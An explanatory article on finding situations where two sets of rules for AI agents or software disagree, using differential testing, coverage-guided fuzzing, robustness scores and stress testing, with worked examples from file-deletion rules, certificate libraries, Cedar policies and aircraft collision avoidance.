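# Finding situations where two sets of constraints disagree

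## What counts as a disagreement between two sets of constraints?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The people who deploy an agent usually limit what it may do, and they often write those limits down more than once. A company may have a written policy and code that enforces it, or last year's rules and a revision meant to change only the wording. Each of these is a constraint specification, a set of rules that determines, for each situation and action, whether the action is forbidden, permitted or required. Two specifications meant to set the same limits can still disagree in a situation that nobody had in mind when writing them. Comparing the texts is an unreliable way to notice this, because very different wordings can set the same limits and nearly identical ones can differ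 in a single odd case. The alternative is to look for a distinguishing situation, in which one specification forbids an action that the other permits.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a file. Rule A permits the deletion if the file is inside the working directory (the folder where the agent does its work) or the user has approved the deletion. Rule B permits it if the agent created the file or the user approved the deletion in the current session. Both rules are sensible attempts to protect the user's files. But if the file is an old one of the user's in the working directory, and the user has never mentioned it, A permits the deletion and B forbids it.

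### Specifications as functions

To compare rules, it helps to treat a specification as a function that takes a situation and an action and returns a verdict: forbidden, permitted, required, or nothing if no rule applies. Researchers in access control, the study of who may do what to which data, have long worked this way. *XACML 3.0 in Answer Set Programming* (2012), on a standard language for access policies, defines a policy's meaning as a mapping from each possible request to one of six values: permit, deny, not applicable, and three kinds of indeterminate result.

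*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version for policies in Cedar, another access-control language. Two policies are equivalent when they permit the same set of requests, however different their code looks. This definition is hard to satisfy. A language model that wrote Cedar policies directly from plain-English requirements produced an equivalent of the reference policy in 132 of 200 test cases.

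Rules in ordinary language fit the definition less neatly, because someone has to read them to reach a verdict. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures the ambiguity of a policy by how much its readers disagree about particular cases. It cites work by Clifford and colleagues in which different executors of the same "constitution" (a list of principles in plain language) agreed only 73% of the time. Strictly speaking, the function for written rules is the text together with a reader, so a new reader can change the verdict even if the rules stay the same.

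### The disagreement region and its two directions

The disagreement region is the set of all situations and actions on which the two specifications give different verdicts. With s for a situation and a for an action:

D = {(s, a) : A(s, a) ≠ B(s, a)}

If "permitted" and "forbidden" are the only verdicts, the region splits into two parts that don't overlap. If Perm(A) is the set of everything A permits, the part that only A permits is Perm(A) minus Perm(B), and the part that only B permits is Perm(B) minus Perm(A). The specifications are equivalent if both parts are empty, and one is uniformly stricter than the other if just one part is empty.

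The direction of a disagreement matters for safety because the two errors have different consequences. Suppose B captures what the user wants and A is the rule that the software enforces. If only A permits a deletion, the agent can delete a file the user meant to keep, without an error message. If only B permits it, the software refuses a harmless deletion, and somebody will probably complain within the day. Overly permissive rules are also harder to notice in ordinary use, since people seldom attempt what they are not supposed to do. But refusals can also do harm, as when a rule stops an agent from revoking a leaked password.

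The repairs also go in opposite directions. When a generated policy fails a check in Vatsa and colleagues' system, the feedback to the model specifies whether to tighten or loosen the policy. If the feedback reported only the failure, the model could loosen a policy that already allows too much. In a demonstration with a music-sharing app, they deleted by hand the rule against downloading embargoed tracks. The checker returned a request in which a producer downloads an embargoed track, so the policy needed tightening. In a run on the requirements for a conference-management system, the first policy didn't let reviewers read reviews they had submitted themselves, so it needed loosening.

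When one set of constraints is known to be right, software testing has names for the two ways the other can be wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines a test oracle as a procedure that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct. If B is the truth, A is unsound where it permits something B forbids, and incomplete where it forbids something B permits. But someone comparing two specifications rarely knows that either one is right. A disagreement then shows only that A, B or both fail to match the intended limits.

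A single agreement percentage doesn't show which grader is more lenient. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares the built-in scoring of a benchmark called tau2-bench with the verdicts of a language model judge on 2,160 agent runs. The two agreed on 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the built-in scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that the built-in scoring passed. Almost all of the disagreements were therefore cases where the judge was more lenient, which matters to anyone planning to use it as a safety check.

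### Silence, defaults and required actions

Most rule sets leave some cases uncovered. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classroom policy, "students cannot use AI for their homework", and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The policy neither prohibits nor addresses this. They therefore ask each reader whether the policy permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. A yes to only the first question means the case is permitted, and a yes to only the second means it is forbidden. Two noes mean that the policy does not cover the case, and two yeses mean that it contradicts itself. *The Logic of XACML* (2011) describes access-control systems that distinguish exactly these four outcomes. Dong and colleagues then average the two answers into one number, which gives gaps and contradictions the same value of one half. That works for measuring ambiguity,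 but a search for disagreements needs to separate them, because a missing rule and a pair of clashing rules need different fixes.

Logicians who study obligation and permission draw a related distinction between weak and strong permission. A code weakly permits an act if it does not prohibit it, and strongly permits an act if it explicitly allows it (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012, *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*). *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of a set of norms that explicitly allows people to have cats or not, and has no norm about bobcats. Under these norms, people may have either animal. If a later norm bans pets in general, the explicit permission for cats can stand as an exception, but there is no such exception for bobcats. Two specifications can therefore agree on every current case but disagree after the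 same amendment.

Software has to answer every request, so it needs a default. *XACs-DyPol* (2020) lists "deny-unless-permit" and "permit-unless-deny" among XACML's procedures for combining the results of several rules. If no rule covers a request, the first procedure denies it and the second permits it. Cedar denies by default. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, its coding agent, Claude Code, also denies an action if a server-side safety check returns no verdict on it.

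Two specifications with identical rules and opposite defaults disagree about every possible situation the rules don't cover, and that may be most of them. Anyone comparing the two has to either settle the defaults first or treat "no rule applies" as a separate verdict, as OASIS's *XACML v4.0* does with its result "NotApplicable". Some of the differences will be harmless. Vatsa and colleagues let the final policy either allow or deny a request that the requirements leave open, so two policies can disagree about that request while both meet the requirements.

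Two specifications can also differ over whether an act is required or merely permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists five normative statuses: obligatory, permissible, impermissible, omissible (one may leave the act undone) and optional. An obligatory act is also permissible, so a specification that requires an act and one that merely permits it both allow the act, and they differ only when the agent doesn't do it. Suppose one rule requires an agent to delete temporary files that contain passwords, and another merely permits it. A test that only checks whether the agent may delete the files will find no difference. The test also has to treat leaving the files in place as an action, which the first rule forbids and the second permits.

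The confusion arises easily in practice. Governatori and colleagues consider a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign allows them. If somebody encodes the exception as an obligation and gives it priority over the ban, it follows that drivers at the sign must make a U-turn.

### The file-deletion example in full

Rules A and B depend on four facts, each true or false:

- I: the file is inside the working directory.
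- P: the user has approved the deletion, in this session or an earlier one.
- C: the agent created the file.
- S: the user approved the deletion in this session.

A permits the deletion when I or P holds, and B permits it when C or S holds. Each forbids it otherwise. The four facts can each be true or false, so there are sixteen combinations.

| Case | I | P | C | S | Rule A | Rule B | Divergence | Possible if S implies P |
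|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | forbids | forbids | none | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | forbids | permits | only B permits | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no | forbids | permits | only B permits | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | yes | forbids | permits | only B permits | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no | permits | forbids | only A permits | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes | permits | permits | none | yes |
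| 7 | no | yes | yes | no | permits | permits | none | yes |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | yes | permits | permits | none | yes |
| 9 | yes | no | no | no | permits | forbids | only A permits | yes |
| 10 | yes | no | no | yes | permits | permits | none | no |
| 11 | yes | no | yes | no | permits | permits | none | yes |
| 12 | yes | no | yes | yes | permits | permits | none | no |
| 13 | yes | yes | no | no | permits | forbids | only A permits | yes |
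| 14 | yes | yes | no | yes | permits | permits | none | yes |
| 15 | yes | yes | yes | no | permits | permits | none | yes |
| 16 | yes | yes | yes | yes | permits | permits | none | yes |

Six cases diverge, three in each direction, and on that count neither rule looks laxer than the other. But an approval given in this session is an approval, so S implies P, and cases 2, 4, 10 and 12 cannot occur. Twelve combinations remain and four of them diverge. Only A permits in cases 5, 9 and 13; only B permits in case 3, where the agent wants to remove a file that it created outside the working directory. One fact about the world, with no change to either rule, has turned an even split into three against one. (These are counts of combinations. Case 9 could come up every day and case 13 almost never.)

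Where the rules disagree also depends on the default. Neither rule contains an explicit prohibition, so they forbid deletions only through the word "otherwise". If an engineer loaded rule B into a system that permits whatever no rule denies, B would permit every deletion. The rules would then disagree only in cases 1 and 3 of the twelve possible cases, and in both, only B would permit the deletion.

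Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes rules much like these. In "acceptEdits" mode, the agent can generally run the delete command inside the working directory without asking. In "auto" mode, a second model reviews such commands, and its default list of things to block includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. An unapproved deletion of an old file in the working directory is therefore roughly case 9. The match is imperfect because in acceptEdits mode the agent asks the user before deleting a file elsewhere, while rule A forbids the deletion. Also, an approval stated in auto mode normally covers one action, while P and S leave its scope vague.

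### Different rules and different behaviour

Whether two specifications disagree is a separate question from whether two AI systems behave differently. A specification sets what an agent may do, and the agent chooses among the permitted actions. Two agents under rule A can act differently, with one deleting old files and the other leaving them alone, even though they follow the same rule. An agent under A and another under B can also produce identical logs for months if neither tries a deletion in cases 3, 5, 9 or 13. And agents sometimes break their rules. Logs are therefore weak evidence about whether two specifications agree. The direct method is to get both specifications' verdicts on the same action in the same situation, whether or not any agent would ever take that action.

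### Divergences, artifacts and real disagreements

A divergence is a found input on which the two verdicts appear to differ, before anyone has checked why. Some divergences are artifacts, which means that the method of comparison produced them and the content of the rules did not. Artifacts have three main sources:

- An inconsistent judge: a language model that decides whether an action complies with a written rule may change its answer when it gets the same question again, so even two identical rules can seem to differ.
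- Mismatched vocabulary: "approved" may cover a standing permission in one specification and a single action in the other, so the comparison treats two different facts as one.
- Impossible inputs: a search may combine facts that cannot hold together, as in cases 2 and 4, where the user has approved the deletion in this session and has never approved it.

A divergence that remains after someone has ruled out all of these is a real disagreement.

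## Can random inputs reveal where two specifications differ?

The table for rules A and B had sixteen rows, few enough to fill in by hand. Real specifications depend on file names, dates, user roles and the history of a session, and nobody can list every combination. The simplest alternative is to try a large number of situations at random and see whether the verdicts ever differ. Software engineers call this differential testing. It works in a loop:

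1. Generate a situation and an action.
2. Run both specifications on them.
3. Compare the two verdicts.
4. Save the input if the verdicts differ, then start again.

For the file-deletion rules, a program could set each of the four facts to true or false at random, with equal probability. The specifications diverge on six of the sixteen combinations, so each attempt has a 3/8 chance of finding a divergence, and ten attempts have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. Some of the divergences found will be the impossible cases 2 and 4, which the program should discard.

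### Testing without a known answer

An ordinary software test pairs an input with its correct result, which somebody has to work out. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, calls evaluating the result "the ugliest problem in testing". Random inputs make this problem worse because a computer can produce millions of them, and no person can check all the results.

The problem still takes a lot of resources to solve directly. *Reparo* (2026) describes a system for generating and checking access-control policies. For each test request, a language model infers from the application's code and README whether to allow or deny it. These expected decisions can also be wrong, so the model later derives them again for the requests where the policy disagreed with them.

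Differential testing avoids this work because each specification serves as a check on the other. Barr and colleagues trace the idea, which is older than the name, to the "pseudo-oracle" of Davis and Weyuker, a second version of a program written by a different team, perhaps in a different language. Davis and Weyuker wanted to test programs that people write because they don't know the answer. N-version programming, a related practice in fault-tolerant computing, runs several versions side by side and takes a vote when they differ. With only two specifications, a vote can't settle a disagreement, and an error that both share produces no mismatch.

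### McKeeman's compilers

McKeeman gave the method its name after several years of using it at the computer maker DIGITAL. He tested C compilers, which translate C programs into machine code. The C standard largely determines what a program should do, so a program should usually print the same output whichever compiler translated it.

The difficulty was in generating programs worth testing. A compiler rejects almost any random string at once, and two compilers that both reject gibberish have revealed very little about themselves. McKeeman therefore built inputs at seven levels of validity:

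| Level | Input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | Tests rarely got past the compiler's first stage, though one overlong line caused a crash |
| 2 | Valid words and symbols in random order | One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000 |
| 3 | Grammatically correct programs | One compiler refused the legal expression 1==1==1 |
| 4 | Programs that also declare their variables and use types correctly | Some programs ran, giving the first interesting comparisons |
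| 5 | Programs that obey every rule a compiler can check without running them | Most programs ran, but many stopped early, usually on a division by zero |
| 6 | Programs that also break no rule while running | Remaining differences were more likely to be bugs |
| 7 | Programs built around a template | Programs printed their variables at the end, so differences became visible |

He produced the programs from a grammar that gave each rule a probability. The generator starts with a placeholder for a whole program and keeps replacing placeholders with randomly chosen definitions until only C code is left. He also made almost-valid inputs by adding or deleting a character or word in finished tests.

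Level 6 deals with differences that aren't errors. The C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two correct compilers may behave differently. McKeeman's system reran every program whose results differed, with checks around its arithmetic, and discarded the test if the program had broken a rule. Someone comparing constraint specifications has a similar problem wherever the requirements leave a decision open.

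The method exposed new bugs every day. Most were in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison, but a significant number were in its own. One compiler treated the condition "if (1.1)" as false, and an expression with 10,000 nested parentheses crashed a server. McKeeman gives examples but no totals, so his paper is better evidence that the method finds errors than of how often it finds them.

### Certificates assembled from parts

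Unlike a C compiler, which produces a program, a constraint specification produces a verdict. The software tested in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, a 2014 study by Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, also produces a verdict, so the study is a closer precedent. SSL and TLS are the protocols that secure web connections. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key and carries the signature of a certificate authority. A software library then accepts or rejects the certificate. Many such libraries exist, and all are supposed to apply the same rules.

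Brubaker and colleagues scanned the internet and collected 243,246 real certificates. Their program built new ones by copying each field from a different, randomly chosen real certificate. It then added up to ten extensions, which are optional fields that can limit what a certificate can be used for, and gave rare values the same chance as common ones. The results, which they called frankencerts, were readable as certificates but often broke the rules about which fields may go together. The program made the issuer named in each certificate match the certificate one level up, rather than choosing it at random, because every library stopped checking when the two didn't match.

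They ran 8,127,600 frankencerts through the libraries and found 208 distinct patterns of disagreement, which they attributed to 15 underlying causes. In all, 62,022 frankencerts triggered a disagreement, or about one in 131. (The program kept at most 512 certificates for each pattern, so the true share may be higher.)

One cause was a bug in the GnuTLS library. Certificates in the old version 1 format have no field to show whether their holder may issue other certificates. GnuTLS was meant to accept them as issuers only if the user's computer already trusted them. But the code switched off one setting while a later check depended on another, so it accepted any version 1 certificate as an issuer. If an application trusted a version 1 authority, any website with a certificate from that authority could forge certificates for any other site. Another library, PolarSSL, ignored the date on which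 a certificate becomes valid.

The study also shows the danger of letting the majority of libraries decide which behavior is correct. An authority can forbid a lower authority from creating further intermediate authorities while still allowing it to certify end users. The standard permits the end user's certificate to be marked as an authority too, but most libraries rejected such certificates. GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted them, but MatrixSSL did so only because it ignored limits on intermediate authorities altogether. A majority vote would therefore have marked GnuTLS, the one correct implementation, as faulty.

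Brubaker and colleagues state that differential testing has no false positives, because if one library accepts a certificate that another rejects, the two must implement different rules. That is mostly fair for deterministic programs like these, though a few of the differences were harmless and allowed by the standard. The claim also depends on what counts as the implementation. MatrixSSL leaves date checks to the application, so the sample application code that ships with it caused it to accept some expired certificates.

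### A formal model against production code

The developers of Cedar, the access-control language from the previous section, routinely use random testing. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* that the developers write each core component twice, once as a short, readable model in Lean, a language in which they can also prove properties of the model, and once as faster production code in Rust. They run each test target for six hours a day, generating millions of inputs for most of them. An input to the authorizer, the component that decides requests, consists of a policy, a request, and data about the users and resources involved.

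This compares two programs that interpret policies. The same loop would compare two policies if one kept the interpreter fixed and changed the policy.

The random tests found 21 bugs. Ten came from comparing the model with the production code, six in the authorizer and four in the validator, which checks policies for type errors. The other eleven came from checking general properties of the Rust code, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back returns the same policy. In one mismatch, the Rust code accepted internet addresses containing octal numbers and the model did not. In another, the model wrongly rejected a valid way of writing an address.

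In an early version of Cedar, a policy could use the size of a piece of text. The two implementations gave different answers because size can be counted in several ways, such as by bytes or by visible characters. The mismatch revealed an ambiguous requirement, though neither program had a coding error in the usual sense. The developers concluded that the feature confused users more than it helped them and removed it. Two written policies that share a vague word may disagree for the same reason.

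### What engineers do with reported differences

A list of mismatches is useful only if someone acts on it. For *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (2019), Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google, interviewed five and analysed the logs of 2,104 differential tests. Most of the tests ran an old and a new version of a system on the same data. Engineers often change a system on purpose, so a difference isn't necessarily a failure. They have to decide whether each difference is expected or explainable, and one respondent wrote that the tests "always require a human to evaluate results".

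If a deliberate change alters every output, a single difference caused by a bug is easy to miss. Engineers can tell the tool to ignore certain differences, but one complained that each team had to build its own way to expire those instructions. Another compared a program with itself and still got a report of a significant regression. Even so, 58% of respondents rated the tests' usefulness at 8 or more out of 10. When comparing last year's rules with a revision, listing the intended changes before the search starts could make the review easier.

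McKeeman had a worse reception. His developers objected that "Nobody would do that", and he advised using the method only on software with few known errors, where it would not add to an existing backlog. The difference may be partly because Google's teams often test with data from live systems, which nobody can dismiss as unrealistic. But such data contains few odd combinations. Brubaker and colleagues list sixteen problems, and certificates from their original collection could trigger only four of them. The other twelve needed invented certificates, which an attacker could also create.

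### The odds of finding a rare disagreement

Suppose each random input falls in the disagreement region with probability p, independently of the others. One input misses with probability 1 − p, and n inputs all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore:

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each random input has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of exposing a difference, then 10,000 inputs will find at least one about 63% of the time. They produce one hit on average, but some runs produce two or three and 37% produce none. It takes about 30,000 inputs to reach 95%. When p is small, the chance that n inputs all miss, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−np), so a 95% chance of a hit takes roughly 3/p inputs.

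Whether that is practical depends on how long each verdict takes. Disselkoen and colleagues report median times of 6 microseconds for the Lean authorizer and 10 for the Rust one. At that speed, 30,000 comparisons take half a second, and testing for a region of one in a billion takes about 13 hours. Brubaker and colleagues needed 25 seconds for every 200 certificates. At that rate, 30,000 inputs would take about an hour and the one-in-a-billion region about twelve years on one machine. If a language model reads a written rule and takes a second per verdict, 30,000 comparisons with two verdicts each take nearly 17 hours in sequence.

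The formula assumes independent draws, but many tools, including the one the Cedar developers use, steer later inputs towards code that earlier ones did not reach. Also, p depends on the generator as well as the specifications. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their random tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce. The other six involved malformed inputs that the generators did not methodically produce, or functions that the tests never called. If the generator cannot produce any input that reveals a difference, p is zero, and running it for longer doesn't help.

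### Several conditions at once

Disagreements are often rare because they require several conditions to hold at once. If a disagreement requires k independent conditions and a random input meets each with probability q, the input meets all of them with probability p = qᵏ. Four conditions at 1 in 10 each give the 1 in 10,000 above, and each further 1-in-10 condition multiplies the average number of inputs needed by ten.

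Conditions that link one part of the input to another are harder to satisfy at random. Suppose a generator for the file-deletion rules invents 1,000 folders and 10,000 files. It independently picks the working directory, the file's location and the file the user once approved for deletion. Assume that all the files are the user's own and that the approval came in an earlier session. The file is inside the working directory once in 1,000 draws, and the approval is for that file once in 10,000. In about 99.9% of draws neither is true, and both rules forbid the deletion. Case 9, an unapproved file in the working directory, takes about 3,000 draws to find with 95% probability. Case 13, where the file is in the working directory and also has the old approval, takes about 30 million.

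The generator can fix this by building the parts in order, so that later parts refer to earlier ones. It could create the folders and files first, then pick a file from the working directory half the time and attach the approval to that same file half the time. Case 13 would then come up in one draw out of four, and eleven draws would be enough.

The Cedar developers also found that when a generator produces policies, data and requests independently, the policies tend to refer to users and attributes that don't exist, so most tests exercise only the error handling. Their main generator starts with a schema, which lists the types of user and resource and their attributes. It then creates data that fits the schema, and finally policies and requests that refer to the data. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in the generated policies were just "true" or "false". The developers added another generator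 that builds more varied expressions, which cut the share to 9.7%.

Cedar's developers also kept a generator whose conditions can contain type errors, because correct policies never test how mistakes are handled. They had hoped it could replace the main generator, with the testing tool steering it towards valid conditions, but the main generator reached more of the core logic and found bugs faster because it was built using what they already knew about Cedar. McKeeman makes the same point about compilers, saying that a good generator has to contain the knowledge a person would need to write good tests. For two sets of constraints, that includes knowing which facts are likely to matter together. A rare combination will still rarely be generated if nobody thought to make it more likely.

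## How can a search be steered towards rare disagreements?

A search that draws inputs at random needs 10,000 attempts on average to meet four independent 1-in-10 conditions at once. If the search can tell which conditions the current input already meets, it can keep the parts that meet them and redraw the parts that affect the other conditions, one condition at a time. Each condition then takes ten draws on average, so the whole search takes about forty.

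A real search rarely has a list of the conditions for a disagreement, so it needs another way to tell which unsuccessful inputs came closer to one. It can look for new combinations of behaviours in the two programs, or measure how far each verdict is from changing.

### Keeping inputs that cause new behaviour

Fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and many fuzzers make new inputs by altering old ones. They often use code coverage as feedback, which means that they keep an altered input if it makes the program run code that no earlier input reached. Petsios, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *NEZHA*, adapted this idea to the comparison of several programs. Their tool keeps an input if the combination of behaviours is new, even if each program has already shown its own part of it. The loop is short:

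1. Pick a saved input at random and alter it, for example by changing one byte.
2. Run every program on the altered input and record what each one does.
3. If that combination of behaviours is new, save the input for further alteration.
4. If one program accepts the input and another rejects it, report a divergence.

The recorded behaviour can be the route each program took through its code, or just its output, such as an error code.

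Petsios and colleagues illustrate the method with two programs that check a file's version number. Program A first rejects odd numbers, then anything outside 1 to 7. Program B first rejects anything outside 3 to 7, then odd numbers. They disagree only about version 2.

| Version | Program A | Program B | New code reached? | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | rejects: odd | rejects: odd | yes | yes |
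| 0 | rejects: out of range | rejects: out of range | yes | yes |
| 1 | rejects: odd | rejects: out of range | no | yes |
| 2 | accepts | rejects: out of range | yes | yes |

A search guided by coverage discards version 1, because 7 and 0 have already triggered those two rejections separately. The new tool keeps version 1 because the two rejections have never occurred together. Adding one to it gives the distinguishing input.

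The main experiment compared six libraries that check web certificates, the task that Brubaker and colleagues tested with frankencerts. The researchers began with 100 groups of 1,000 real certificates, none of which caused a disagreement, and ran 100,000 altered inputs for each group. They also tested the frankencerts generator and Mucerts, a later tool that builds on it and uses one library's code coverage as feedback.

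| Method | Feedback | Distinct disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| NEZHA | combinations of error codes | 521 |
| NEZHA | combinations of code paths | 491 |
| NEZHA's alterations | total coverage of all six libraries | 400 |
| Mucerts | coverage of one library | 19 |
| Frankencerts | none | 10 |
| NEZHA's alterations | none | 0 |

The fairest comparisons are between the rows that use NEZHA's own alterations, since only the feedback changes. In those rows, most of the gain came from having feedback about all the programs, and a smaller part from tracking combinations. The figure of 521 somewhat overstates NEZHA's success, because it counts distinct combinations of error codes, which the feedback steers the search towards, and several combinations can come from one bug. Frankencerts and Mucerts found 3 and 15 disagreements that NEZHA missed, probably because they rearrange whole certificate fields,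 while NEZHA has no built-in information about the format.

The code repository for Columbia University's *NEZHA* has been read-only since 2019. But *The HTTP Garden* (2024), which compares programs that parse web requests, uses the same measure of combined code paths as *NEZHA*.

### Scoring how close a situation is

Rules about quantities allow finer feedback, because one can measure by how much a situation meets or breaks them. Suppose rule A requires a self-driving car to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front, and rule B requires a gap of at least 30 metres. A car travelling at v metres per second covers 2v metres in two seconds. With a gap of g metres, A is therefore satisfied by a margin of g − 2v, and B is broken by a margin of 30 − g. The score for "A permits, B forbids" is the smaller of the two:

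score = min(g − 2v, 30 − g)

A situation with a positive score is a distinguishing one. At 5 metres per second, the best gap is 20 metres, which scores 10, while gaps of 12 and 28 metres each score 2. For the other direction, "B permits, A forbids", the score is min(g − 30, 2v − g). At 25 metres per second, the best gap is 40 metres, which also scores 10. A is the more permissive rule below 15 metres per second, and B is more permissive above that speed. At exactly 15, both require 30 metres.

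The score is useful mainly before the search has found anything. At 5 metres per second, both rules permit a gap of 60 metres and both permit a gap of 45, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer either. The scores for "A permits, B forbids" are −30 and −15, which shows that shortening the gap is the right move. (A score of exactly zero needs a direct check. At this speed it occurs at 10 metres, where the rules disagree, and at 30, where they agree.)

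Adding the two margins instead of taking the smaller one would leave the search with no guidance on which gap to try, because the sum, 30 − 2v, doesn't depend on the gap. At 5 metres per second, the sum is 20 for every gap, including 100 metres, which both rules permit.

The units of the margins also affect which gap scores best. If A's margin is in seconds, g/v − 2, and B's is still in metres, the best gap at 5 metres per second moves from 20 metres to about 26.7, although neither rule has changed. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) deals with this by rescaling each margin to between 0 and 1, according to the range of values it can take.

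### Rules about behaviour over time

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences of events over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Its original semantics returns only true or false, but a later, quantitative semantics returns a number, called robustness, whose sign matches that verdict. According to *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017), the quantitative semantics started the field of falsification by optimisation, in which a program searches for inputs that make a system break its requirements.

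The number comes from a few simple steps, most of which *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out:

- A condition such as "the gap is at least 30 metres" scores the gap minus 30.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lowest of the scores it joins, and "or" takes the highest.
- "Always" amounts to an "and" over every moment, so it takes the lowest score in the period. "Eventually" amounts to an "or", so it takes the highest.

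If ρ(A) and ρ(B) are the robustness of rules A and B, the score for "A permits, B forbids" is min(ρ(A), −ρ(B)). The following-gap score is the special case where only a single moment is considered.

Suppose a revision of the 30-metre rule lets the gap fall short as long as it recovers within two seconds. A car's gap, recorded once a second, is 40 metres, then 25, then 35 after that, so the margins are 10, −5 and 5. The original rule's score is the lowest margin, −5, so it forbids this. The revision's score is the lowest of the best margins within two seconds of each moment. Those are 10, 5 and 5, so its score is 5. The score for "the revision permits, the original forbids" is the smaller of the revision's score and the original's score with its sign flipped, which is min(5, 5), or 5.

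Existing falsification tools can run this kind of search. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) notes that falsifying the negation of a property produces an input with that property. So if we give the tool the requirement "whenever A permits, B permits", any violation it finds is a distinguishing situation. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) explains that the tool only needs to observe which outputs follow from which inputs.

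### Where one aircraft system fails and another does not

The largest worked example of a search for differences between two safety systems comes from aviation. Collision-avoidance systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS is the older system and ACAS X is its replacement. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for simulated encounters that ended in a near collision under a prototype of ACAS X but not under TCAS. Such encounters are very rare because both systems are safe and ACAS X is safer overall. In other simulations, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

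Their method, differential adaptive stress testing, runs two copies of a simulator side by side, one for each system. Both start with the same two aircraft in the same positions. At each step the search chooses a random seed, which determines how the pilots fly when they are not following an instruction, and gives it to both copies. It learns which sequences of seeds earn the highest reward. The reward has three parts:

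- For ACAS X, a fixed bonus if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. If they don't, the search loses points equal to their closest distance.
- For TCAS, the same terms with the signs reversed.
- For both, the logarithm of the probability of the pilots' actions, so that likelier encounters score higher.

The researchers searched from 2,700 starting positions, with 3,000 iterations each, and kept the ten best paths from each start. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 paths from 10 starting positions contained a near collision. When the researchers reversed the roles of the two systems, 39 paths from 22 starting positions contained one. Several paths from one start may be variants of the same encounter, so the number of starting positions is probably the better guide to how many distinct encounters the search found. The search looks for failures rather than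 sampling ordinary flights, so neither number is an accident rate.

The findings showed a trade-off in ACAS X's later alerts. They reduce unnecessary alarms, but in one encounter, where an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, the instruction from ACAS X came too late. TCAS had alerted both aircraft earlier. TCAS performed worse in another encounter, where it instructed two aircraft to cross in altitude and then reversed the instruction just before they did.

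Lee and colleagues report a comparison of guided and random search only for the version of their method that tests one system, not for the differential version, which compares two. The guided search found more near collisions in 100 encounters as computing time increased, while the random search found none in the same time. In the differential version, the same random seed can produce different pilot behaviour once the two systems have given different advice, so the two simulations can end up in different circumstances. Someone comparing two sets of written rules can avoid this by fixing the situation and the action before getting a verdict from either set.

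### Language models that choose the next input

Random alterations waste many attempts because they are made without regard to what the input means. In the past two years, researchers have used language models to choose the alterations instead. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to search for disagreements between security libraries that check certificates, login tokens and sign-in messages. The agent proposes a change, a separate component builds and signs the altered message, and every library receives the same bytes. The agent then uses the resulting disagreements and a memory of earlier attempts to choose its next proposal.

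Across 47 libraries, the system found about twice as many unique differences as the strongest earlier tool. The maintainers of wolfSSL, a widely used library, confirmed and patched two severe vulnerabilities that it found. The agents cannot invent a disagreement, because the libraries, not the model, produce the verdicts. But they can overlook whole categories of disagreement, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that the system's finds cluster in the kinds of behaviour the agents are told to explore.

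*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) addresses a task closer to comparing last year's rules with a revision. A language model writes tests meant to give different results on the old and new versions of a program. After each round, the tool shows the model which changed lines its tests have missed in either version, since a deleted check exists only in the old one. The tests reached 90.7% of the changed lines on average and exposed a difference in 78.2% of 463 proposed code changes. Reaching a changed line therefore doesn't guarantee a visible difference, though some of the changes may have had no visible effect.

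Language models also have drawbacks as fuzzers. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025), which built reasoning models into the fuzzer AFL++, identifies slow responses and a lack of variety as problems to solve. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) warns that inputs written by a model may miss subtle differences, and favours coverage-guided fuzzing. In *DIFUZZI* (2026), a model writes the program that generates inputs and a coverage-guided fuzzer runs it, so the model doesn't have to produce every input itself.

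### Flat scores

Guidance fails if most inputs look equally bad. Petsios and colleagues showed this by limiting the number of error codes that three of their libraries could return. With 32 codes the search found far fewer disagreements than with 256, and with 16 it found none.

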